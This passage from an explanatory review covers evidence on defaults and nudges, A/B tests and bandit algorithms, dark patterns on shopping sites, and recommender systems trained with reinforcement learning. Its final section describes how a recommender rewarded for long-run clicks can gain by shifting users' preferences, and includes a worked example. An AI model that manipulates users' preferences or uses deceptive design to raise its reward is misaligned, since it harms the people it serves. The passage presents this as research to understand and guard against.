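People's existing preferences also limit how much a default can change their choices. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that nudges work about as well on people who are deliberating as on people acting automatically, and that telling people about a nudge doesn't weaken it. Whether people already wanted the nudged option matters more. This fits the online donor experiment, where most people agreed to donate when they had to answer. In that experiment, opt-out mainly added people who were willing to donate but had not said so.

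### From enrolment to savings

Madrian and Shea measured how many people joined a pension plan. The policy is meant to give people more money in retirement, and joining a plan does not guarantee that. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), several of whom had pioneered the research on automatic enrolment, tried to track the savings themselves. At nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, they compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

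For each employee they calculated an equivalent constant contribution rate, the steady share of income that would have left the same amount in the account at the end of the job. The calculation counts the employer's contributions only if the worker got to keep them, and it subtracts cash withdrawn on leaving. Across the nine firms, the automatic policies raised this rate by an average of 0.6% of income. Extrapolating from first-year contributions, as the earlier research did, would have given 2.6%.

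Much of the difference arises because workers who are not automatically enrolled catch up by joining later and raising their contributions faster than those who started on the default. Job changes account for another part. In plans run by the investment company Vanguard, 29% of new employees leave within a year and 52% within three, often before they have earned the right to keep the employer's contributions. Workers in the nine-firm study who left their jobs withdrew 42% of their account balances as cash.

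Automatic increases also did less than expected. An early programme, Save More Tomorrow, had raised saving from 3.5% to 13.6% of pay, but only among employees who had agreed to the increases in advance. When 21 plans made increases the default, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase and 29% accepted the third. Choi and colleagues point out that acceptance is higher at Vanguard, around 60%. Using the higher rates raises the estimated combined effect of automatic enrolment and increases from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, which is still far below the older estimates.

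Nine firms are a small sample, and a withdrawal is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who has lost a job may need the money more now than at 70. Laibson told the trade magazine PLANSPONSOR that automatic features are still "a net positive for our workers", though they do not build long-run wealth. The research team's proposals include making old pension accounts harder to empty and carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next job.

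### From registration to transplants

The gap is wider still in organ donation. A registered donor has to die in circumstances that allow transplantation, a hospital has to identify the case in time, and staff usually ask the family. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised actual donation from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, about 16%, which is much less than the difference in registered consent. Their estimate also relied on comparing countries, which differ in their hospitals and attitudes as well as their defaults.

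More recent studies follow countries that switched to opt-out organ donation. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, analysed Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales. The odds of donation rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the law, and the switch added nothing on average. But *Does implementing opt-out solve the organ shortage problem?* found substantial gains in Argentina and Wales. It compared each with a synthetic counterpart built from countries that had kept their law, while Dallacker's team estimated one average effect for all five countries.

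Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six countries that switched to opt-out organ donation with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, an increase that chance could explain. Living donors, who usually give a kidney, fell by 29%. In accompanying surveys and experiments, people were less willing to donate while alive when they thought opt-out had already solved the shortage. When countries were considered individually, the fall was statistically clear only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which all switched during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals postponed many planned operations. The pandemic also affected the comparison countries, but perhaps not to the same degree, so the 29% figure is less secure than the survey evidence for the mechanism.

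*Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when families were asked about donation. In England, the share of families who agreed fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the number of deceased donors fell from 1,432 in 2019 to 1,207 in 2025. Evaluators commissioned by the government thought the new law was unlikely to have caused the fall in consent, which coincided with a drop in public confidence in the health service.

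The Dutch law came closer to Thaler and Sunstein's required choice. The government pressed every adult to register a decision and recorded those who did not reply as having "no objection". Many people refused, and among potential donors whose registration doctors had checked, the share with a recorded "no" rose from 16% in 2017 to 39% in 2025. More potential donors had also registered a "yes", but overall consent stayed at around 35%.

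In both countries, fewer than half of families agreed to donation when the dead person had simply not objected. Families can learn what their relative wanted from an active registration, but they learn very little from silence under an opt-out law. The review *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019) takes a more favourable view of the evidence. It argues that presumed consent does raise donation, but as one factor among many, and it stresses investment in hospitals and transplant services. The importance of other factors is hard to dispute, since even the studies that favour opt-out find big differences between countries.

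### The average effect of a nudge

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications. The average, after a correction to the data, was d = 0.43. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If nudged workers save 6% of their pay, others save 5%, and the standard deviation is 2.5 points, then d is 0.4. For yes-or-no outcomes, analysts often use this formula:

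d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who say yes in each group, and arcsin is in radians. The increase in pension participation from 49% to 86% gives 0.82. Starting from 50%, a d of 0.43 would raise the share to about 71%.

An average of published results can be too high because successful experiments are published more often than unsuccessful ones, a problem called *publication bias*. Suppose a nudge does nothing, and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 people. Their results will vary by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. If journals publish only the significantly positive results, those above 0.39, the published average will be 0.47. With 5,000 people in each group, it will be only 0.05. It is therefore a warning sign when small studies report much larger effects than big ones, and Mertens and colleagues found that pattern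 in their data. They judged the bias to be moderate and kept 0.43 as their main result.

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data by averaging over many statistical models. Some models estimate how likely each kind of result was to be published, and others use the relationship between a study's precision and its result. Models that fit the data better get more weight.

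| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d (95% credible interval) | Corrected, using only each study's most precise result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.49) |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.12) |

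The article's title is stronger than these figures justify. For all nudges together, the data were about equally likely whether the average effect was zero or not. The most precise results alone favoured a real effect by about three to one. The evidence against an average effect was strong for information nudges and fairly strong for assistance. For changes to structure, including defaults, the evidence was inconclusive.

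### Whether the average means anything

Two other replies appeared alongside Maier's. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, showed that the reported effects stop abruptly around zero, as one would expect if unfavourable results were missing, and that 63% of effects lie below the published average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three further corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, but put more weight on how much the effects varied. Even if bias was severe, 95% of effects would lie within about 1.0 of an average of 0.08, ranging from serious harm to very large benefit. They also named defaults as an exception to their general pessimism.

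In *Meaningless Means #1*, a 2022 post on the blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn objected to averaging the effects at all, with or without correction. They looked up the studies with the largest and smallest effects in two categories. Among reminders, the smallest effect came from labelling a vegetarian meal "dish of the day" in Denmark, and the largest from bedtime text messages to teenagers. The texts had no overall effect on sleep, but the meta-analysis included only the positive result for the 20 white participants.

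The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta on some days and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, who ran the study, replied that it did not involve a nudge. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a reanalysis from September 2026, attributes the large d to a tiny standard deviation, which resulted from giving everyone who finished the plate the same score. Measured by calories eaten over the whole meal, d was about 0.8.

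The same reanalysis questions how the corrections arrive at an average effect near zero. Of the observed effects, 91% are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about as many nudges must backfire as help, so the models treat the missing negative results as unpublished. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most do little and some do a lot. Both explanations fit the published data, and the models cannot show which is correct.

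Replication Index calculates the average of only the effects that go in the intended direction, and gets 0.26 from Maier's model and 0.44 from one of the others. These averages follow mostly from the spread of the effects, since any bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an average of 0.24 on its positive side. If the models are right about the variation, some nudges may work well, but the averages don't show that a policymaker can tell in advance which ones.

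DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this argument by obtaining the records of two American nudge units, including unpublished trials. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people taking the desired action by an average of 1.4 percentage points, or 8% of the starting level. Nudges in a comparison set of trials from academic journals raised it by an average of 8.7 points, or 33%. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences in the kinds of nudge.

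The units' trials started from a take-up rate of about 17%, at which an increase of 1.4 percentage points corresponds to a d of roughly 0.04. That is close to Maier's corrected average, but these trials were large enough to show clearly that the effect is above zero. The increase is the best available estimate of what a redesigned letter or form from a government office achieves. It is less informative about defaults, which made up little of the units' work.

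### Nudges and systemic reform

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, two behavioural scientists who had worked on nudges, argued in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022) that their field had misdirected public policy. The "i-frame" treats social problems as failings of individuals, to be corrected one choice at a time, while the "s-frame" focuses on the system of laws, taxes and institutions. Chater and Loewenstein say that nudges draw attention away from larger reforms, and that companies with an interest in blocking reform encourage this. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which helped popularise the personal carbon footprint.

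Experiments support the idea that nudges can distract. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) found that people became less supportive of a carbon tax when they could also choose to make green electricity the default. This effect disappeared when participants learned that the default would achieve little and that the tax would cost less than they feared. But these are survey opinions, and it's much harder to show that a government dropped a tax or a mandate because it had a nudge.

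Defenders of nudging answer that nudges and systemic reform work together, and that a government which cannot pass a carbon tax may still be able to change a form. British pensions are a good example, because the law obliges employers to enrol their workers and to contribute, which makes the default part of a systemic reform. Opt-outs did not increase significantly as the minimum total contribution rose from 2% to 5% and then 8% of pay, although workers who left also gave up a growing employer contribution. The American evidence on withdrawals favours Chater and Loewenstein, since the most promising remedies are rules about access to savings, not better enrolment forms. Their criticism seems strongest where officials offer a nudge as the whole solution to a large problem.

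### Small averages and large exceptions

When a government must send everyone the same letter, the letter's average effect matters. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, conclude that a given nudge can work well, fail or backfire, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. A learning system with enough traffic doesn't need to predict this, because it can try many versions and keep the one that performs best.

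If the effects of possible designs average 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.3, roughly as in Maier's model, the best of 20 designs picked at random will have an effect of about 0.6 on average. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the spread in the meta-analysis comes from very different behaviours and populations, while 20 versions of one web page have much more in common. With few visitors, the apparent winner may also owe its lead to chance. Still, the average becomes a less useful guide to what a system will find as the variation widens and the system can test more versions.

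Averages also hide differences between people. A message that raises the purchase rate by 20 percentage points among one visitor in ten, and has no effect on the rest, has an average effect of 2 points. A system that can recognise the responsive tenth could show the message only to them.

The results of such a search depend on the outcome it measures. A system rewarded for pension enrolments would have adopted automatic enrolment within months, because enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. Many of the withdrawals came only years later, when workers changed jobs.

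## Websites that learn which presentation sells, from the 1990s

Mail-order advertisers compared versions of an advertisement long before the web, but they had to print each version and wait weeks for replies. From the 1990s, a web shop could show two visitors different versions of a page at the same time and record what each bought. Google ran its first test of this kind in 2000 to find out how many search results to put on a page. The largest sites now run thousands of tests a year.

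### A/B tests and bandits

An *A/B test* is a randomised experiment on visitors. Suppose the kettle shop has two descriptions of its warranty, A and B. The site's software shows each visitor one of them at random and counts the sales. After 10,000 visitors have seen each version, A has sold 400 warranties and B has sold 500. If the versions were equally good, the gap between their sales rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of a full point is very unlikely to be luck. The shop shows everyone version B and moves on to the next test.

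A website can find out which version of a page sells more without knowing why. Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, a book chapter by the designer Harry Brignull, describes a British government test from 2013 with more than a million visitors. People who had just renewed their vehicle tax online saw one of eight pages inviting them to join the organ donor register. Of those who saw the plain request, 2.3% registered. The best page added two sentences asking whether the reader would accept a transplant if they needed one, and 3.2% registered. A page that added a photograph of a group of people did worse than the plain request. The government's Behavioural Insights Team attributed the best page's result to reciprocity, the wish to return favours, but the same page would have done best even if that explanation were wrong.

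An ordinary A/B test shows half the visitors the worse version until the test ends. A *bandit algorithm* instead shifts visitors toward the better version as evidence comes in. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, because a gambler facing several machines also has to divide their plays between trying each one and using the best so far. The simplest method shows the best version so far to 90% of visitors and a random version to the rest.

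*Thompson sampling*, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933, keeps a range of plausible sales rates for each version. For each new visitor, the algorithm draws one rate at random from each range and shows the version with the higher draw. If A has sold 4 warranties to 100 visitors and B has sold 5 to another 100, the ranges overlap heavily, and only about 62% of the next visitors see B. That share rises to about 86% if A has sold 40 and B 50 to 1,000 visitors each, and to nearly 100% if they have sold 400 and 500 to 10,000 each.

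A *contextual bandit* also uses what the site knows about each visitor, such as their location or past clicks, and can settle on different versions for different people. Li and colleagues (2010) tested one on 33 million logged events from the Yahoo front page. They estimated from these logs that it would have drawn 12.5% more clicks than a bandit that treated all readers alike. The estimate is fairly trustworthy because the system that produced the logs had chosen stories at random.

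### When the measure leaves out regret

Suppose the shop now tests an ordinary warranty box against a pre-ticked one, again with 10,000 visitors each.

| | Ordinary box | Pre-ticked box |
|---|---|---|
| Warranties sold | 400 | 900 |
| Sold to people who wanted one | 360 | 360 |
| Sold to people who did not | 40 | 540 |

If the reward is sales, the pre-ticked box wins easily, although its extra sales all go to customers who did not want a warranty. If the shop subtracted one point for every unwanted sale, the ordinary box would score 320 and the pre-ticked box −180. But the sales log does not record which sales were unwanted. Bandit researchers use the word *regret* for the reward a system loses by not always showing the best-performing version, not for customers' regret about a purchase. An algorithm that keeps regret low in this sense will send almost every visitor to the pre-ticked box.

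The ticket resale site StubHub ran a test of this sort in 2015. Some visitors saw the full price from the start, while others saw the fees only at checkout. Blake and colleagues (2021) report that the second group spent about 21% more, partly because they picked better seats. StubHub then switched the whole site to showing fees only at checkout. Revenue would have risen whether or not those buyers were happy with their seats.

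A bug can score better in a test than the working version of a website. Kohavi and colleagues (2012), who ran experiments at Microsoft, described a test in which a fault gave users of the search engine Bing very poor results. Queries per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked more advertisements. Microsoft's analysts recognised the problem and argued for a better measure, how often people came back. This correction depended on someone noticing the problem, which Brignull thinks is uncommon. He thinks a business will usually adopt a more profitable design without much discussion of whether users understood it.

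### Position bias

Websites also learn from ordinary clicks on their lists, but *position bias* distorts this data. People notice and select items partly because of where they appear in the list. Joachims and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students using Google and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. The students still clicked more often on whichever result came first.

A *click model* separates the item from its place. The basic version is

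P(click) = P(examined at that position) × P(attractive)

The first factor is the chance that a visitor looks at that position, and the second is the chance that a visitor who looks at the item will click it. For example, item X might be in first place and item Y in third.

| | Position | Share of visitors who examine it | Attractive to | Clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | First | 100% | 30% | 30% |
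| Y | Third | 50% | 40% | 20% |

A naive learner compares the raw click rates, 30% and 20%, and keeps X on top. Dividing each click rate by its examination rate gives 30% for X and 0.20 / 0.50 = 40% for Y, so Y should go first. Swapping them raises total clicks from 50 to 55 per 100 visitors, with 40 for Y and 15 for X.

The site can estimate the 50% by varying Y's position at random. If 40% of visitors click Y when it is first and 20% when it is third, then they examine the third position half as often as the first. This gives the ratio between the two examination rates, but not the rates themselves. If only 80% of visitors examine the first position, both items are a quarter more attractive than the table shows, but Y is still more attractive than X by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

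The correction becomes less reliable further down the page. If only 2% of visitors examine a position, each click there counts as 50, and a few accidental clicks can send a poor item to the top. The model also assumes that a fixed share of visitors examines each position, which is not quite right. Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared several models on search results whose order they had varied. A *cascade model*, in which people read downward and leave when they find something worthwhile, fit best for the top few places. In this model, the share of people who reach third place depends on how good the first two items are.

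Evidence from Expedia supports the distinction between examining an option and liking it. The travel site had shown some customers hotels in random order. Ursu (2018) found that a higher position made people more likely to click on a hotel, but once they had clicked, its position made no difference to whether they booked. Position bias may therefore matter less for sales than for clicks, at least where people read a page of details before paying. A click rate corrected for position still measures only clicks, so a misleading headline that draws them is "attractive" in the model's sense, and the correction would move it up the page.

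### Choosing which options to show

A site can also choose what goes on the list. *Assortment optimisation* is the search for the set of products that earns the most, given a model of how people choose. Let w_i stand for exp(v_i), the weight of product i in the logit model, and give the option of buying nothing a weight of 1. If r_i is the profit on product i, the expected profit per visitor from offering a set S is

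R(S) = Σ r_i w_i / (1 + Σ w_i)

with both sums running over the products in S. Suppose the shop has three kettles. The steel one earns £12 and has weight 1, the glass one earns £8 and has weight 1, and the plastic one earns £3 and has weight 2.

| Kettles offered | Profit per visitor | Visitors who buy |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | £6.00 | 50% |
| Steel and glass | £6.67 | 67% |
| Steel, glass and plastic | £5.20 | 80% |

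The shop makes the most profit by hiding the plastic kettle, its visitors' favorite. Some people who would have bought it buy a more expensive kettle instead, and the extra profit from them outweighs the profit lost from those who leave. In the logit model, removing an option at fixed prices can only make customers worse off on average.

Adding a product makes the new profit a weighted average of the old profit and that product's own profit, so it helps only if the product's own profit is higher than the old profit. Adding glass helps because £8 is more than £6, but adding plastic doesn't because £3 is less than £6.67. Talluri and van Ryzin showed in 2004 that the best set under the logit model always consists of the most profitable products down to some cut-off. A shop with 20 products can therefore find the best set by checking 20 sets instead of all the million or so possible ones.

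In that problem the retailer removes options to make money. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, keep the original options and add new ones to change how a group's members choose among the originals. They consider three possible goals, which are to make people agree, to make them disagree, and to promote one item. Disagreement is the difference between two people's probabilities of choosing an option, summed over all the original options and all pairs of people. A "person" can also be a segment of people, such as homeowners.

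Suppose Ann gives the car a weight of 3 and the train 1, while Ben gives the car 1 and the train 3. Ann drives 75% of the time and takes the train 25%, and Ben does the reverse. Adding the differences between their shares gives a disagreement of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Now suppose both can also cycle, and both give the bicycle a weight of 4. Ann's shares for car and train fall to 37.5% and 12.5%, and Ben's to 12.5% and 37.5%. Disagreement halves because both now cycle half the time, but Ann still prefers the car to the train three to one.

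Adding an option can also create disagreement. If the car is the only option, everyone drives. Suppose Ann's weight for the car is 4 and Ben's is 1, and the city adds a bus that both give a weight of 2. Ann now drives 67% of the time and Ben 33%. They disagree because Ann values the car more, even though they value the bus equally.

Promotion means adding options so that as many people as possible have the target as their favourite among the originals. The plain logit model rules this out, since the ratio between two options never changes. Tomlinson and Benson therefore also use models with *context effects*, in which an added option can change the preference between two others, as decoys do. In one of them, each option z has a pull on the value of every other option x:

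value of x in the set = v_x + the sum of the pulls on x from the options present

If the target has a value of 0 and its rival 0.5, people choose the rival 1.65 times as often as the target. Adding an option that raises the target's value by 1 without changing the rival's makes the target 1.65 times as popular as the rival, even if hardly anyone chooses the added option.

Finding the best options to add is *NP-hard* for all three aims in models with context effects, which means no known method solves every case in reasonable time as the number of candidates grows. Agreement and disagreement are NP-hard even under the plain logit model. Promotion becomes easy under some restrictions. For example, if there are two original options and the added options affect everyone in the same way, the designer can add every option that helps the target more than the rival.

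Tomlinson and Benson ran their methods on three existing datasets. For a survey of how people in the San Francisco area travelled to work, the fitted model recommended adding cycling and walking to bring city and suburban residents closer together on driving versus public transport. As with Ann and Ben, it predicted that both groups would do less of each. Using data on 97,009 insurance choices, they tried to make the less popular policy in each pair the favourite by adding other policies. This was possible for 252 pairs. At its more careful settings, their algorithm succeeded for all 252, while repeatedly adding whichever policy helped most failed for 37% of them.

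All these successes are predictions from a model, and nobody showed the new choice sets to anyone. The estimated pulls may also be wrong, because the insurance customers chose which policies to view. Someone who looks at a costly policy may already lean toward a similar one, and the model would then mistake that preference for the costly policy's influence. A site could check with an A/B test that adds the option for randomly chosen visitors.

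### Dark patterns on shopping sites

Brignull coined the term *dark pattern* in 2010 for an interface design that leads people into choices they did not intend or would not make if well informed. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured how common these designs are by building a crawler that, like a shopper, found product pages, chose a size or colour, put the item in the cart and went to the checkout. It covered 53,180 product pages on 11,286 English-language shopping sites and saved about 13 million pieces of text. Software grouped similar pieces into 10,277 clusters, which the researchers searched by hand.

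*Dark Patterns at Scale* found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, or 11% of those examined, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. Low-stock messages were the most common (632), followed by countdown timers (393) and messages about other shoppers' activity (313). Another 169 were cases of *confirmshaming*, in which the button for declining is worded to shame the shopper, such as "No thanks, I hate saving money". Only seven involved a site adding an item to the shopper's basket without asking.

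The count leaves out designs that rely on colour or layout, which the crawler missed, but includes stock warnings and deadlines that may have been true. To check such claims, Mathur and colleagues sent the crawler back every four hours for five days. On 140 sites, they found 157 timers that restarted when they ran out or expired without ending the offer. In total, 234 of the 1,818 patterns were deceptive, including these timers, false stock levels and invented shoppers.

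A crawl cannot show how sites arrived at their designs. Some probably found them through testing, but a small shop can install a fake timer without testing anything, because outside companies supply such features ready-made. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 of these companies, two of which openly advertised deceptive messages.

### Experiments on dark patterns

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured how these designs affect people. They gave American adults a survey about privacy, then falsely told them that they had been signed up for a data protection plan, free at first and with a monthly fee later. The researchers revealed the deception at the end. The control group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild design, with a ticked box for "Accept and continue (recommended)" above "Other options". To decline, they had to choose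 the latter and then say that they did not wish to protect their data. In the aggressive version, people who still refused had to sit through up to three screens of information with ten-second timers. A final prompt then asked them to confirm, and answering "No, cancel" counted as accepting.

| Design | Accepted | Accepted, if those who quit count as refusing | Quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% | not reported |
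| Mild | 26% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 11.1% |

The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one had no significant effect on their mood. For this reason, Strahilevitz (2022) calls the mild patterns the most insidious, in slides with the same title as the article. A firm that checks its A/B tests for complaints and lost customers would therefore catch the aggressive design but probably miss the mild one.

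A second experiment, with 3,777 people, tested designs separately and varied the fee. At $8.99 a month 19.8% accepted, and at $38.99 a month 17.3% did, a difference that could be due to chance. The presentation of the offer affected acceptance far more than raising the price fourfold did. Compared with the plain page, dark patterns raised acceptance from 7.2% to 17.8% among people with no education beyond high school, and from 17.8% to 22% among graduates.

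Half the participants also had to answer a double-negative question about whether they would "prefer not to decline" the plan. A third of them said yes and so accepted it. When asked afterwards, only half of those who had accepted knew they had. The warranty table has no column for whether buyers knew what they had accepted, and an ordinary A/B test would have logged every acceptance as a sale.

Effort also strongly affects choices in experiments closer to normal browsing. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) had people install a browser extension that randomly changed the cookie banners they saw on real websites. Even without dark patterns, people accepted all cookies more than half the time. Hiding the other choices behind an extra click raised acceptance most, and purely visual changes had a smaller effect. Defaults can have an even larger effect. In a Chilean government study with over 70,000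 participants, which Deceptive Design describes, switching cookie tracking from on to off by default raised the share who rejected it by 86 percentage points.

Warning people seems to offer limited protection. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later experiment by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, in which more than 1,700 people signed up to a mock streaming site and made six privacy choices. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private setting every time, but repeated prompts, altered defaults and extra clicks still led many of these people to give up data. Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty (2026) conclude in *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* that the experiments consistently show an effect, though its size varies widely.

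### Testing for harm as well as for effect

A design that changes behaviour may still help people, as the donor register page arguably did. In *The transaction test*, Bogliacino, Pejsachowicz and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a design helps or harms. Participants first say how much data protection is worth to them, between €0 and €5. They then choose between two entertainment packages that differ only in data protection and price. The package that shares their data is cheaper, but the discount is always €2.50 less than the value they stated, so anyone who takes it contradicts their own valuation.

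Among 7,430 people in six European countries, 38% made the inconsistent choice on a plain page and 47% did so on a page with a dark pattern. Hiding the data terms behind further clicks had the largest effect, 12 percentage points. A prompt asking people to review and confirm their choice made no real difference. The high rate on the plain page suggests that many people found the task confusing or had only a rough idea of what data protection was worth to them.

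In a second experiment, the researchers assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them the value of their package minus its price. An emotional message with a coloured button raised inconsistent choices by 18 points when it promoted the worse package and lowered them by 15 points when it promoted the better one. An A/B test that measured selections would have shown both versions to be effective. Few businesses know what their customers value, so most could not run this experiment on live traffic, but a regulator could run it in a laboratory on a copy of the page.

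### Nudges fitted to the person

If people respond to different nudges, a site can gain by matching the nudge to the person. Peer and colleagues (2020) tried this with nudges toward stronger passwords. They measured people's decision-making styles and used the results to choose each person's nudge. In two large online studies, matching made the nudges up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one. The fourfold figure is the best of several comparisons, and the outcome was the strength of one password.

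Matz and colleagues (2017) reported similar gains in advertising. They matched Facebook advertisements to personality traits inferred from the pages people had liked, and found up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than with mismatched or untailored ones. Eckles and colleagues (2018) objected that Facebook's software decides who sees each advertisement and learns from the responses. The groups seeing different messages may therefore have differed in other ways, and some of the gain may have come from Facebook's targeting.

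In their first experiment, Bogliacino and colleagues tested a personalised promotional image, chosen to suit how extroverted each participant claimed to be. It increased inconsistent choices, but by less than hiding the data terms did. Because the comparison was with a plain page, the result does not separate the effect of matching the image to the participant from the effect of showing a promotional image at all.

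Knowing whom to nudge is a separate problem. Athey and colleagues ran a field experiment in which more than 53,000 American students could receive reminders to renew their financial aid. In one year, the reminders raised early renewal by 6.4 percentage points from 37%. They helped most among students with a middling likelihood of renewing, and targeting the students least likely to renew worked badly. A system needs experimental data to learn whom to remind, because records of who renewed do not show who would have renewed without a reminder.

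A recent design uses a language model to do the matching. In *Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Santilli, Alipour and Moghaddam (2026) built a household energy dashboard that records clicks, hesitation and facial expressions. From these signals, the model classifies the user as intuitive or analytical and estimates their attention and readiness to change. It then picks one of 23 nudge strategies and writes a message. Users can give each message a thumbs up or down, and the system uses the record to make later selections.

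Thirteen software architects judged the plan and 15 people used the dashboard. The users rated the messages 4.73 out of 5 on average, but there was no control group and nobody measured whether they used less electricity. The reported rise in happiness, from 0.0002 to 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, is too small to mean much. The safeguards are also weaker in the prototype than in the plan. The plan has a separate component that checks every message before the user sees it, and one of the architects praised this separation. The prototype instead relies on instructions against manipulation in the prompts of the model that writes the messages.

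## Recommender systems and the incentive to change what users want, from 2016

An A/B test measures which version of a page does better now. A recommender system makes recommendations to the same person day after day, so what it shows on Monday can affect what that person clicks on Friday. If engineers reward the system only for the next click, this influence is a side effect, but if they reward it for clicks over weeks, influencing the person becomes one way to earn the reward.

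### From the next click to the long run

In 2016, Covington and colleagues described how YouTube's software narrowed millions of videos down to hundreds, then ranked those by how long it predicted the user would watch each one. Such a system is myopic, because it picks the best next video and ignores the effect on later visits. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains a policy on the total reward over a sequence of steps:

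r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current step and r₁ is the reward from the next one. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only the current step counts. When it is 0.9, a click ten steps away is worth about a third of a click now.

By 2019, YouTube was using a reinforcement learning method called REINFORCE to pick candidate videos. The method makes a video more likely to appear if high rewards followed its earlier showings. But the records of those showings come from older policies, which chose videos differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a demonstration with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, in which the old policy showed the worst item most often and the best one least. A learner that uses these records without correcting for this favours the mid-value items and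 gives the best one under 5% of showings. If it weights each record by how likely the new policy is to show the item relative to the old one, it finds the best item.

Minmin Chen, one of the YouTube system's designers, said in a 2019 talk that it had raised total views by nearly 1% and was YouTube's most successful launch in two years, according to The New York Times. By then Facebook had built its own reinforcement learning platform, Horizon, and used it to decide which notifications to send. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a system at the Chinese video app Kuaishou that optimizes over a longer period. It aims to shorten the time between a user's sessions, so its reward depends on the user coming back. Kuaishou launched it throughout the app and reports lasting gains in retention and daily users.

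Long-horizon training was still far from universal in 2026. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) says that developers typically train the models that pick candidates on short-term objectives. It also says that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed systems that use reinforcement learning, learn to agree with an existing ranking model rather than maximise long-term reward. The paper's music recommender maximises reward over a listening session, with γ set to 0.9. The reward is one point for a like and up to a tenth of a point for the share of a track the user hears. The recommender was tested only on past data.

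Researchers measure long-term outcomes more often than they train systems on them. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tracked retention as well as watch time and likes in a week-long A/B test on a short-video platform. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) trained a ranking system partly on users' answers to questionnaires, and found that both stated satisfaction and watch time rose. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) didn't ask users whether they were satisfied, and instead treated longer interactions and higher total reward as evidence of long-term satisfaction.

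### Why changing the user can pay

The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the concern to a wide audience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that a system can maximise clicks by showing people what they like, but also by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two more reasons why some preferences lead to more engagement than others. The platform may have more content to suit them, and people with a strong taste for one kind of content can engage more than people with neutral tastes.

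Suppose a system shows a user one item per round, and the user at first clicks 60% of the items on topic A and 40% of the items on topic B. Each showing of B raises its click rate by 5 percentage points, up to 90%, while A's rate never changes.

| Round | B's click rate in that round | Expected clicks so far, always showing A | Expected clicks so far, always showing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
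| 5 | 60% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 80% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 11 | 90% | 6.6 | 7.15 |
| 20 | 90% | 12 | 15.25 |

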